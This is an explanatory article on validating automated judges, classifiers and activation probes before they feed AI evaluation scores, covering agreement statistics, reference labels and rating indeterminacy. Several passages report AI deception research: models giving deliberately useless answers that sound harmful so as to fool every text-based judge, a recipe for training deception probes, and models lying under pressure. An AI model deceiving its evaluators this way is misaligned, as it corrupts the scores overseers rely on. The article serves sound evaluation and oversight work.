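# Validating automated judges and probes before they count towards an evaluation score

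## Judges, probes and the scores they feed

An evaluation score is a number that summarises how an AI system performed on a fixed set of test items. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and researchers, buyers and regulators use them to compare systems. Each score is named after a property people care about, such as honesty, harmlessness or correct problem-solving, which is called the score's target property.

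Many scores are averages of verdicts that a program issues on each answer, and nobody observes the target property for most of those answers. A proxy signal, or proxy, is any automated output that evaluators use instead of observing the target property. An automated judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) instructed to grade or compare the outputs of other systems. A classifier is a model that sorts text into fixed categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". A test suite is a set of small programs that run a system's code and check the result. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than the text it produces.

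All of these proxies make errors, and the errors affect the score. Evaluators can find out how large the errors are only by observing the property directly, without the proxy. They can have an expert read the answer, run the result and check it, or watch the behaviour itself. A proxy can count towards a score if its results agree well enough with these direct observations.

### Why evaluators use proxies

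The most obvious reason to automate grading is that human experts are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), working professionals compared documents, slides and spreadsheets from AI systems with ones made by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine comparisons per system on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. Even at an hour each, one expert would need about a year of full-time work to grade a single system. The team also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They released it because experts are expensive, but they do not consider it a full substitute. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, divides each replication into hundreds of separately graded requirements.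 In early trials, grading by human experts took tens of hours.

Some properties also don't show in the output. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer dangerous requests with text that sounds harmful but is useless because of deliberate errors. These answers fooled every text-based judge and classifier in the study, and a human reader without expert knowledge would probably do no better. On mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the answers, a probe on the models' activations separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones. In cases like this, the proxy may be the only practical way to detect the property, which also makes it the hardest kind of proxy to check.

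### From an answer to a number

To use a judge, an evaluator writes an instruction that describes the property, adds the test item and the system's answer, and requests a verdict in a fixed format. A short program then turns the verdict into a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Yan distinguishes three arrangements in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*. In direct scoring, the judge grades one answer alone; in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two; in reference-based evaluation, it compares the answer with a prepared model answer. Pairwise verdicts only show which answer is better, so evaluators convert them into a score, either a win rate or an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players from their game results.

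The judge's task can be narrower than the score's name suggests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by first putting a model under pressure to misstate a fact, then asking it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. The judge only extracts the position each answer takes on the fact, and an ordinary program compares the positions. The program records a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the position the model takes consistently in its neutral answers. The team chose this method because judges proved unreliable when asked to make the comparison directly.

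A classifier takes a text, with no written instruction, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The evaluator picks a threshold above which the text counts as, for instance, harmful.

A probe needs training first. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a typical recipe for detecting deception:

1. Take a factual statement and present it twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
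2. Record the activations at one layer of the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot simply pick up whether the finished statement is true.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses weights that bring the number close to 1 after the dishonest instruction and close to 0 after the honest one.

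The probe produces one number for each token of a new answer. The evaluator averages these numbers and applies a threshold to the average. The training labels in this recipe record which instruction the model received, so users have to establish separately whether a probe that can tell the two instructions apart also detects lying elsewhere.

Ren and colleagues' honesty score is one minus the share of items on which the model lied, so a model that lies on 300 items out of 1,000 scores 0.70. A composite score combines several such scores into one number. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. One of them, AA-Briefcase, is a set of office-work tasks. Panels of language models check the work against lists of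 criteria and compare pairs of submissions, and the company fits an Elo rating to the results. It then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to a total out of 100. Five of the nine evaluations, which together carry 60% of the weight, depend at least partly on a language model's verdicts. The rest rely on test suites and similar programs, which are also proxies.

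Composite scores exist for safety as well. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the center's Risk Index, which covers six tests for high-risk behaviour.

### Systems A and B

In an invented example, a research group wants to know which of two systems, A and B, is more honest. It puts each system under pressure to misstate facts on 1,000 items, much as Ren and colleagues do. Experts read a random 100 answers from each system. An automated judge grades all 1,000, and a probe scores the activations behind them. Each component's honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of answers it marks as lies, and the composite is the plain average of these scores.

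| Component | Answers per system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Judge | 1,000 | 76 | 69 |
| Probe | 1,000 | 80 | 70 |
| Composite | | 77.0 | 71.3 |

A leads B by 5.7 points on the composite, and the whole lead comes from the judge and the probe. The experts found 25 lies in each sample of 100 answers. This doesn't refute the lead, because with lies this common, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two samples this small by about 6 points. The experts could easily have missed a real difference as large as A's lead. It is equally possible that A and B are alike and that both proxies happen to favour A.

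To find out, the group can start with the 200 answers that the experts read. The judge graded those as well, so each carries two verdicts. The experts' verdict is the reference label, the result of direct observation against which the group compares the proxy. Items that carry both a reference label and the proxy's output make up a validation set. (Some papers call it a calibration set.) Counting a lie as a "positive", the group can sort the 200 answers into four cells:

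| | Experts: lie | Experts: honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: lie** | 40 | 15 |
| **Judge: honest** | 10 | 135 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the proxy flags. The experts found 50 lies and the judge flagged 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.80. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the proxy leaves unflagged, here 135 of 150, or 0.90. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, here 0.70. It is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an uninformative one.

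Reporting only that judge and experts agree on 175 answers out of 200, or 87.5%, would be simpler, but when faulty items are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have a high agreement rate. Ren and colleagues report a single rate of this kind, 86.4%, from a hand-labelled validation set of 150 examples. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find the faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark where 5.5% of the items were faulty. A panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the items, but a panel that flagged none would still have been right about 94.5% of them. The models in the study found between 9% and 20% of the faulty items, while a single human judge found 47%. Yan describes the same pattern in an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted more than 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source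 but caught only 30–60% of the unfaithful ones.

The two error rates also explain why the raw share of flagged answers is a biased estimate. The experts found lies in 25% of the 200 answers, and the judge flagged 27.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general relation, which in words is:

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

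This judge would flag 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.275 of the answers as lies, when the true share is 0.25. The bias looks small only because missed lies and false alarms nearly cancel at this rate of lying. If just 5% of the answers were lies, the same judge would flag 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.135, almost three times the true share. Grading more answers with the judge would not remove the bias, because it comes from errors in the individual verdicts.

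### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A proxy is reliable if it returns the same verdict when rerun on the same item or a trivially altered copy. It is valid if its verdict about the target property is correct. Reliability is much simpler to test because it requires no experts, and it is easy to mistake for validity.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how judges respond to changes in surface features such as length or format, which should not affect a verdict, and to changes in substance, which should. Judges that scored 0.945 for holding steady under surface changes scored only 0.319 for responding to changes in substance. A judge that returned "honest" for every answer would be perfectly steady but useless. Agreement among several raters has the same weakness if they all work from the same flawed material. Caban (2026) makes this point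 in *Measurement Without Validity*, arguing that raters who agree on a distorted signal are agreeing on the distortion.

Reliability still matters, since a judge that gives contradictory verdicts on the same item in two runs cannot be right both times. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, therefore excludes any automated grader whose verdicts match on fewer than 90% of items across three gradings. It also compares graders' verdicts with physicians' labels.

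### Two gaps between a verdict and a property

A score can be wrong because the proxy's verdict differs from the correct label. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crowded images, measures this gap. Automatic grading marked 851 of 1,800 answers correct (47.28%), while three human reviewers who audited the same answers accepted 793 (44.06%). The audit lowered the accuracy of five of the six model runs and left one unchanged, so the grading errors mostly favoured the models.

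Even when a judge's labels are correct, a score can fail to measure the property it is named for, and a better judge will not fix that. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count false assertions by AI agents working in a team. Its judge in effect looked for any contradicting statement, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake counted as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the fault when the researchers scored their labels in the same way. The fault was also more common in one arm of the experiment than in the other, which biased the comparison.

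Ren and colleagues argue that many honesty benchmarks actually measure accuracy, meaning whether the model's beliefs are true. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A benchmark that graded accuracy perfectly but reported it as honesty would therefore tend to favour models trained with more computation, which were if anything less honest in this sample. Their own measure doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that dodged every question would receive a perfect honesty score.

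Both gaps can occur in the case of A and B. The ten lies that the judge labelled as honest belief are an example of the first. The second would occur if the experts had marked every false statement as a lie, because a system that knew less would then look less honest, however carefully the experts read.

### Why the check comes before admission

Suppose the group publishes totals of 77.0 for A and 71.3 for B, and checks the judge only afterwards. The judge scores A 7 points above B and carries a third of the weight. If that gap were entirely error, it would account for 2.3 points of A's 5.7-point lead, and readers couldn't detect this from the totals. Publishing the component scores helps, but not always enough. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating in the index total, while the rating on its website can keep changing. Raschka points out in *aa intelligence index* that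 the published components may then no longer average to the official total.

By that stage the owners of the score also have reasons to leave it alone. Removing a component breaks comparison with earlier results and may reorder a ranking that people already cite. A developer whose system does well has a further reason to keep the score unchanged. A measure that rises with capability also makes it easier to present improved capabilities as evidence of safer behaviour, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Even a group with no stake in the outcome has a problem once it has seen the results, because any standard it now sets for the judge is also a decision about whether A wins. An admission rule, a criterion that a proxy must meet before its output enters the score, avoids this problem only if the group sets it before seeing the results.

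Index owners sometimes drop components. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA v2, a version of the GDPval tasks judged by a rotating panel of language models. The company removed the evaluation from the index in version 5.0, but totals from the earlier version still include it.

Experts usually need to check only a sample of a proxy's decisions, so validation need not bring back all the labour the proxy was meant to save. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five domain experts relabelled a sample of decisions from each of three judges, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had written the answer. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, which is the paper's justification for using the judges at scale. Many evaluations give readers less evidence.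 Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that allows for chance. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share in the field as a whole may well be lower.

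## What counts as direct observation

When the research group sorts its 200 answers into four cells, it treats every expert verdict as correct, so every disagreement counts as a mistake by the judge. The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity are therefore only as trustworthy as the experts' verdicts. Evaluators also take reference labels from a vote among non-experts, the outcome of running a program, or a log of what a system did.

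### Five kinds of reference label

| Reference label | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | How most ordinary readers take a text | Anything that needs specialist knowledge; what the minority saw |
| Expert verdict | Whether an answer meets a professional standard, in one specialist's view | Whether another specialist would agree |
| Expert consensus after discussion | What specialists accept once they have compared their reasons | Mistakes they share; whether one of them simply gave way |
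| Executed and checked result | Whether the output works, or matches a known answer | Whether sound reasoning produced it; inputs nobody tried |
| Observed behaviour | What the system did in this situation | Why it did so; what it would do elsewhere |

A crowd's majority label is weakest when the crowd is split. If four in ten readers call a comment toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", the same as for a comment that nobody calls toxic. Those four readers may belong to the group that the comment mocks, but the label doesn't show this.

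An evaluator who relies on a single expert, or any single careful reader, can't tell whether another reader might notice different things. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people independently marked the errors in the same machine-written summaries. In one round they marked 176 and 154 passages, and the overlap between the two sets was about 0.20 on a scale where 1 means identical markings. In another round it was about 0.11. More lenient matching raised these figures only to 0.34 and 0.28, respectively.

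Discussing disagreements corrects careless errors, but it also hides how hard an item was. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish checked 500 sentences in which software had labelled the names of people, places and organisations. They agreed on 414 and decided the final labels for the other 86 by consensus. A judge's mistake on one of those 86 is more forgivable than a mistake on a sentence both readers found easy, but the final labels don't show which sentences were which.

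Checking a judge on items where experts agree can reveal errors that overall agreement hides. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an automated judge that sorted models' replies to users who disagreed with them. For one four-way category, the outcome of the disputed claim, the judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did (0.52 against 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper attributes much of the difficulty to the category itself. But on the items where both experts gave the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, against 84–96% for the other categories. The judge seems to have distinguished the four options differently from the experts. When the researchers merged the options into "kept" and "dropped", the match rose to 85.2%.

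Running and checking a result is the firmest reference for most items. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks whether AI agents fill in bibliographic records correctly, and simple text matching settled 94.1% of the fields. The hard cases included DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, where an agent gave the preprint's DOI and the reference record gave the published article's. The judge treated such a pair as a mismatch, while the human annotator saw two versions of one work and chose a milder category. Checking can't settle whether this is an error, because both DOIs are real and the answer depends on what the score's designers want to count. An unattended test suite is a weaker reference, since it can pass a program that fails on inputs the suite's author didn't consider.

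Observing behaviour establishes what a system did, but often little else. If an AI agent deletes a file it was told to keep, the log proves the deletion but doesn't show whether the agent disregarded the instruction or lost track of it, and a score for obedience may depend on the difference. For deception, this gap leaves some probes without any agreed reference. Direct observation can also miss rare behaviour. A system that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without an incident (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

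### When the reference is wrong

Suppose experts give the right yes-or-no verdict on 90% of items, and an evaluator compares three judges with them.

| Judge | Verdicts that are correct | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of items, independently of the experts | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on exactly the items the experts get wrong | 90% | 100% |

The judge and the experts are both right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An evaluator who picks the judge with the highest agreement will choose one that repeats the experts' mistakes over one that makes no mistakes.

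A judge can repeat these mistakes without seeing the experts' verdicts, because the same features of a text can mislead both the judge and the experts, as with the dangerous-sounding but useless answers described earlier. And 90% is not a pessimistic figure for human accuracy, since the human judge who looked for faulty items in the BLiMP grammar benchmark found fewer than half of them.

Errors in expert labels can distort a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity more than its measured agreement. If 250 of 1,000 answers are lies, and experts correctly label 90% of the lies and 90% of the honest answers, they label 225 real lies and 75 honest answers as lies, 300 in all. A perfect judge flags all 250 real lies, but these include only 225 of the 300, so its measured sensitivity is 225 ÷ 300, or 0.75. Its measured specificity is 675 ÷ 700, or 0.96. Youden's J is then 0.71, almost the same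 as the 0.70 of the judge that graded A and B. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were lies, the experts would label 140 answers as lies, 45 of them correctly, and the perfect judge's measured sensitivity would fall to 45 ÷ 140, or 0.32.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) draws the general conclusion that such rates describe agreement with the annotator, and gives a correction. It requires that evaluators know the experts' own error rates, and that the judge's mistakes be independent of the experts' once the true answer is given. In the example with 250 lies, the judge flagged 250 answers, of which the experts called 225 lies and 25 honest. Let x be the number of real lies among the flagged answers and y the number of honest ones. Then:

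0.9x + 0.1y = 225

0.1x + 0.9y = 25

The solution is x = 250 and y = 0, which correctly shows a judge with no false alarms. For the judge that shares all the experts' mistakes, the right-hand sides of the same equations become 300 and 0, because it flags 300 answers and the experts call every one of them a lie. The solution is then x = 337.5 and y = −37.5. A negative number of answers is impossible, which shows that the assumption is broken. With a judge that shares only some of the experts' mistakes, the result can look reasonable and still be wrong.

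Evaluators rarely know their experts' error rates, so when a judge and an expert disagree, they can't easily tell which one is wrong. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's hate-speech labels matched existing human labels on 6,772 items and differed on 1,066, or 13.6%. The paper treats the mismatches as noise from the judge. But if the human labels were right 90% of the time, a flawless judge would still have disagreed with 10% of them, so the 13.6% alone doesn't show how much of the noise came from the judge.

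### When several ratings are defensible

Many rating tasks have items with no single right answer, unlike the items discussed so far, which each had one even if the experts missed it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons. An instruction can be ambiguous, with too little context to tell what the speaker meant, or vague, because it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Rating indeterminacy means that a careful rater could defend more than one rating of the same item.

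In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine two decisions that evaluators make when validating a judge, before they compare it with human raters. The first is what to ask the raters. Under forced choice, a rater must pick one option, "toxic" or "not toxic". With response sets, a rater ticks every option that seems reasonable, and may tick both. The second is how to combine the ratings. Hard aggregation keeps only the most popular option, while soft aggregation keeps the share of raters who chose each one. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic, it becomes "not toxic" under hard aggregation and 0.4 under soft aggregation.

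Both decisions can change which judge looks best. Here is an invented comment, rated by a large group of people and by two judges that answer the same question many times over:

| Rater | Picks "toxic" when forced to choose | Finds "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 58% |
| Judge X | 40% | 43% |
| Judge Y | 55% | 60% |

Under forced choice with hard aggregation, people's label is "not toxic", which X matches and Y does not. X also does better under soft aggregation, matching the 40% exactly while Y is 15 points off. But if the label is used to remove any comment that at least half of all readers could reasonably call toxic, people's response sets show that this comment should be removed. Y would remove it and X would leave it up. Y is 2 points off the response sets, and X is 15 points off. Y is clearly the better judge for this purpose, even though the forced choices favour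 X.

The two figures for people differ by 18 points because 30% of the 60% of raters who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call this share β (here 0.3). Forced choices would do much less harm if β were the same for people and every judge, but it varies a lot between models and between tasks.

The researchers tested this on toxicity ratings from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, using five commercial models as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often with the human labels, so the usual validation would select it. The researchers then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to allow or suppress a comment. With β at 0 for the human raters, Sonnet was still the best judge. With β at 0.3, Mistral Small was the best, and Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 34.5% lower.

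That figure depends on a value of β that nobody measured in people. The dataset contains only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values and modelled the response sets that would follow. They defend 0.3 as plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, while the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. This is weak support because the only human ratings available for that comparison were forced choices, and they themselves argue that closeness to forced choices is a poor guide.

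*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the revised version published later in 2025, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a largest loss of 31%. A fuller text of the revised study shows that the usual measures don't always mislead. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a standard agreement statistic picked the same judge as a direct test of bias. But on another, rating summaries for fluency, a forced-choice measure picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by a further 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human response sets were again modelled. There is therefore good evidence that the mechanism can reverse a ranking of judges, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so with real raters.

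The remedies are cheap enough to use anyway. The simplest is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to choose it, which removes the need to guess what a forced "no" conceals. Where that is impossible, evaluators can collect response sets. If they already have a pile of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that asking for both kinds of rating on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit. (Those ratings, too, were simulated.)

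### Three law students and three judges

Expert reading seems indispensable for assessing legal reasoning, but a small study shows that expert ratings can sometimes establish little. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason about how the Court would rule. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated its reasoning on 22 cases. They recorded whether each of the four steps in the Court's legal test was present, how comprehensive each step was compared with the Court's own assessment (from 1 to 5, or 0 if missing), and how concise the reasoning was overall. Three language models then acted as judges under the same instructions.

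The students' agreement on comprehensiveness, after allowing for chance, was only 0.09. Yet their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and they agreed exactly on whether a step was present in 97% of cases. Raina and colleagues call the low figure an artefact because nearly all the ratings sit at the top of the scale, so chance alone would already produce a great deal of agreement. That is right, but it also makes the 87% weak evidence, since three people who gave every step a 4 or a 5 without reading it would do at least as well. All three students ranked the study's three ways of prompting the model in the same order, which is better evidence that they perceived something in common. The averages therefore seem usable, but the score for any one answer is not very informative.

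The judges' comprehensiveness scores correlated with the students' average at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. The judges agreed with one another at 0.41, far better than the students did. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, and follow a pattern of their own.

The conclusion may be correct, but these correlations alone aren't enough to support it. When raters agree at only 0.09, the average of three of them is still mostly noise. A standard formula for combining raters puts the reliability of that average at about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly tracked what the students' ratings had in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of the reliability. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes a slightly different kind of scale. Against that ceiling, 0.33 is respectable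 and 0.16 is still poor. The study does establish that nobody has validated these judges for grading individual legal arguments, which is reason enough to keep their grades out of a score.

The example also shows the limits of using a known outcome as the reference. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 77% of the time. Two of the three prompts matched that accuracy, and the third got one more case right. Across 60 rated answers, the students' comprehensiveness scores had almost no relation to whether the prediction was correct (a correlation of 0.08). The Court's own reasoning is also an imperfect reference. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printed material sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis partly because the parties didn't dispute it. The model never received the parties'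 submissions, so it could not have reasoned the same way.

### Does an expert verdict define the property?

Statistical work on automated judges makes two incompatible assumptions about whether human experts can be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines an answer as correct if humans judge it correct, and assumes that they agree or have already resolved any disagreement. An expert panel's collective judgment therefore cannot be wrong, and an automated judge can at best match it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses separate symbols for the human label and true correctness, so experts can be wrong just as automated judges can.

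The first view is strongest for properties such as helpfulness or toxicity. It is hard to say what would make a comment toxic if no informed reader, from any group it might affect, found it toxic. A judge that labelled such a comment toxic would be measuring something else. Another worry is practical. Once evaluators allow that the judge may be right and the experts wrong, they can explain away any bad validation result.

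However, experts make mistakes that they would acknowledge. A mathematician who accepts a flawed proof withdraws the verdict when someone points out the gap, which would make no sense if the verdict defined correctness. Toxicity ratings can also be mistaken, though this is less obvious. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the ratings a person would consistently endorse when working carefully from the ratings that person actually gives, which can include lapses of attention. They also require evaluators to name the population of raters, such as users in one region or licensed radiologists.

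The second position seems better for nearly every score, with an adjustment. A single expert's verdict is always evidence of something further. For a proof, it is evidence of a mathematical fact, which the whole profession could be wrong about. For toxicity, it is evidence of the considered judgement of a particular population, and another population could judge differently without either being wrong. Evaluators can ask what would persuade the expert to withdraw the verdict. If the answer is a fact that can be checked, they should check it where practical. If the answer is only further reflection or another reader's reasons, they need more raters and should state who those raters are.

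This matters most when a judge may be better than the available raters. For example, a strong model may well grade advanced mathematics better than non-specialists do. Higher agreement with the raters cannot show that the judge is better, because agreement falls as the judge stops making the same mistakes they do. The same limit applies to the alternative annotator test, a rule for deciding whether a judge can replace one of several human raters.

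Evaluators need a reference more reliable than the raters for at least a few items. They can grade both the raters and the judge on items with known answers, such as proofs with a deliberately inserted error. They can also have better-qualified people review items more slowly, seeing both verdicts without knowing which came from the judge. This review should include a random sample of the items on which the judge and raters agree, because mistakes they share appear only there. In the table of three judges, the one that shared all the experts' errors would have produced no disagreements to review.

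Sometimes a partial reference is enough to support the comparison that matters. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* recomputed its results using only the 94.1% of fields that text matching had settled. The models ranked in the same order, so the ranking didn't depend on whether the judge or the annotator was right about preprints. If no stronger reference exists for even a few items, the evaluator can still publish the score as a prediction of what a named group of raters would say, but has no basis for claiming that the judge is more accurate than those raters.

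## How agreement between a proxy and human raters is measured

Evaluators use several common statistics to measure how well a proxy matches the reference labels. A judge can look excellent on one statistic and mediocre on another. These differences are largest when the property being judged is rare, as the most serious kinds of misbehaviour usually are.

### One judge and 1,000 transcripts

Suppose experts read 1,000 transcripts of an AI system at work and find bad behaviour in 50. A judge flags 25 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950.

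| | Experts: bad | Experts: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: flagged** | 25 | 10 |
| **Judge: not flagged** | 25 | 940 |

Percent agreement, written pₒ, is the number of items to which the judge and the experts give the same label, divided by the total number of items. Here it is (25 + 940) ÷ 1,000, or 96.5%. It does not account for how easy the experts' labels are to match, and in this example a judge that flagged nothing would reach 95%.

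Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Chance agreement, written pₑ, is what to expect if the judge flagged the same number of transcripts but picked them at random. The experts call 5% of the transcripts bad and the judge flags 3.5%, so:

pₑ = 0.05 × 0.035 + 0.95 × 0.965 = 0.9185

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.965 − 0.9185) ÷ (1 − 0.9185) = 0.57

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that flags nothing gets 0, since its chance agreement is also 95%. The correction is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all of them. The best judge agreed with the reference labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

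Sensitivity and specificity show which kind of error the judge makes, which a kappa of 0.57 does not. The judge flagged 25 of the 50 bad transcripts, a sensitivity of 50%, and passed 940 of the 950 fine ones, a specificity of 98.9%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.49. It equals the share of bad transcripts the judge flags (50%) minus the share of fine ones it flags (1.1%). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.74. It contains the same information as J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

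The estimate of J is less precise than it looks because the sensitivity comes from only 50 transcripts. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 36% to 64%, so J could plausibly lie between 0.35 and 0.63.

### The effect of rare positives

The next table applies the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to sets with different shares of bad transcripts.

| Bad transcripts | Agreement | Kappa | J | Flags that are correct |
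|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.7% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 19% |
| 5% | 96.5% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 71% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 98% |

Percent agreement is highest in the top row, but a judge that flagged nothing would score even higher there, at 99.5%. Kappa rises and then falls even though the judge's error rates stay the same, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against comparing kappas from sets with different shares of positives. It also describes two graders that pass every item. Their observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

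J doesn't change with the share of transcripts that are bad, which is also a drawback. When only 0.5% of transcripts are bad, four in five of the judge's flags are false alarms. Anyone who has to act on each flag would want to know this, but they can't tell it from J.

Some researchers drop kappa because of how it behaves when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does this for its validation sets and reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK and AC1 assume much less chance agreement than kappa does on such sets, which makes them a poor choice for evaluating a judge of rare behaviour. On the 1,000 transcripts, PABAK is 0.93 for the judge and 0.90 for a judge that flags nothing, and the corresponding AC1 values are 0.96 and 0.95. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement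 alongside the chance-corrected figures, which is safer. A low kappa on a lopsided set is often a sign that the set has too few positives to show whether the judge can find them, and collecting more positives fixes this.

Random sampling is a slow way to find bad transcripts, since 100 random transcripts would include only about five. Evaluators can instead have experts read every transcript the judge flagged plus a sample of the rest, but the raw counts then overstate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the experts read all 35 flagged transcripts and 35 of the 965 unflagged ones. They would find 25 bad transcripts among the flagged and, on average, about one among the unflagged, which gives a sensitivity of 96% when the true figure is 50%. To correct this, evaluators have to count each unflagged transcript in the sample about 28 times, because it represents about 28 unflagged transcripts. The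 estimate then depends on whether the experts happened to find one missed case or none, so they would need to read many more unflagged transcripts.

### Ratings on a scale

Automated judges often give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose human raters score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Pearson's correlation (r) answers the question of whether the judge gives higher marks where people do. For each answer, it multiplies the human mark's distance from the human average by the judge's mark's distance from the judge's average, adds up the products, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1:

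r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If a judge marks every answer exactly one point lower than the human raters do, its correlation with them is 1, even though it never gives the same mark. This is because calculating the correlation subtracts each side's average mark, which removes any constant offset. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, therefore also reports the judges' average mark minus the human average, which would be −1 in this example.

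Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested whether the choice between correlation and kappa matters in practice. They had 54 models grade 1,994 answers that three people had also graded. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but nine of those fell short of the human raters on kappa.

Ordinary kappa goes to the opposite extreme, since it counts a mark that is one point off as just as wrong as one that is four points off. For the four answers it is −0.23. Quadratic weighted kappa answers a more useful question, namely how large the disagreements are compared with those chance would produce. It squares the gap between the two marks, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

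κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)²oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²eᵢⱼ

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got mark i from one rater and j from the other, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The average squared gap is 1 in the example and would be 3.5 if the marks were paired at random, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71. The judge gets this respectable figure despite being wrong every time, which shows that weighted kappa can hide many small errors in the same direction.

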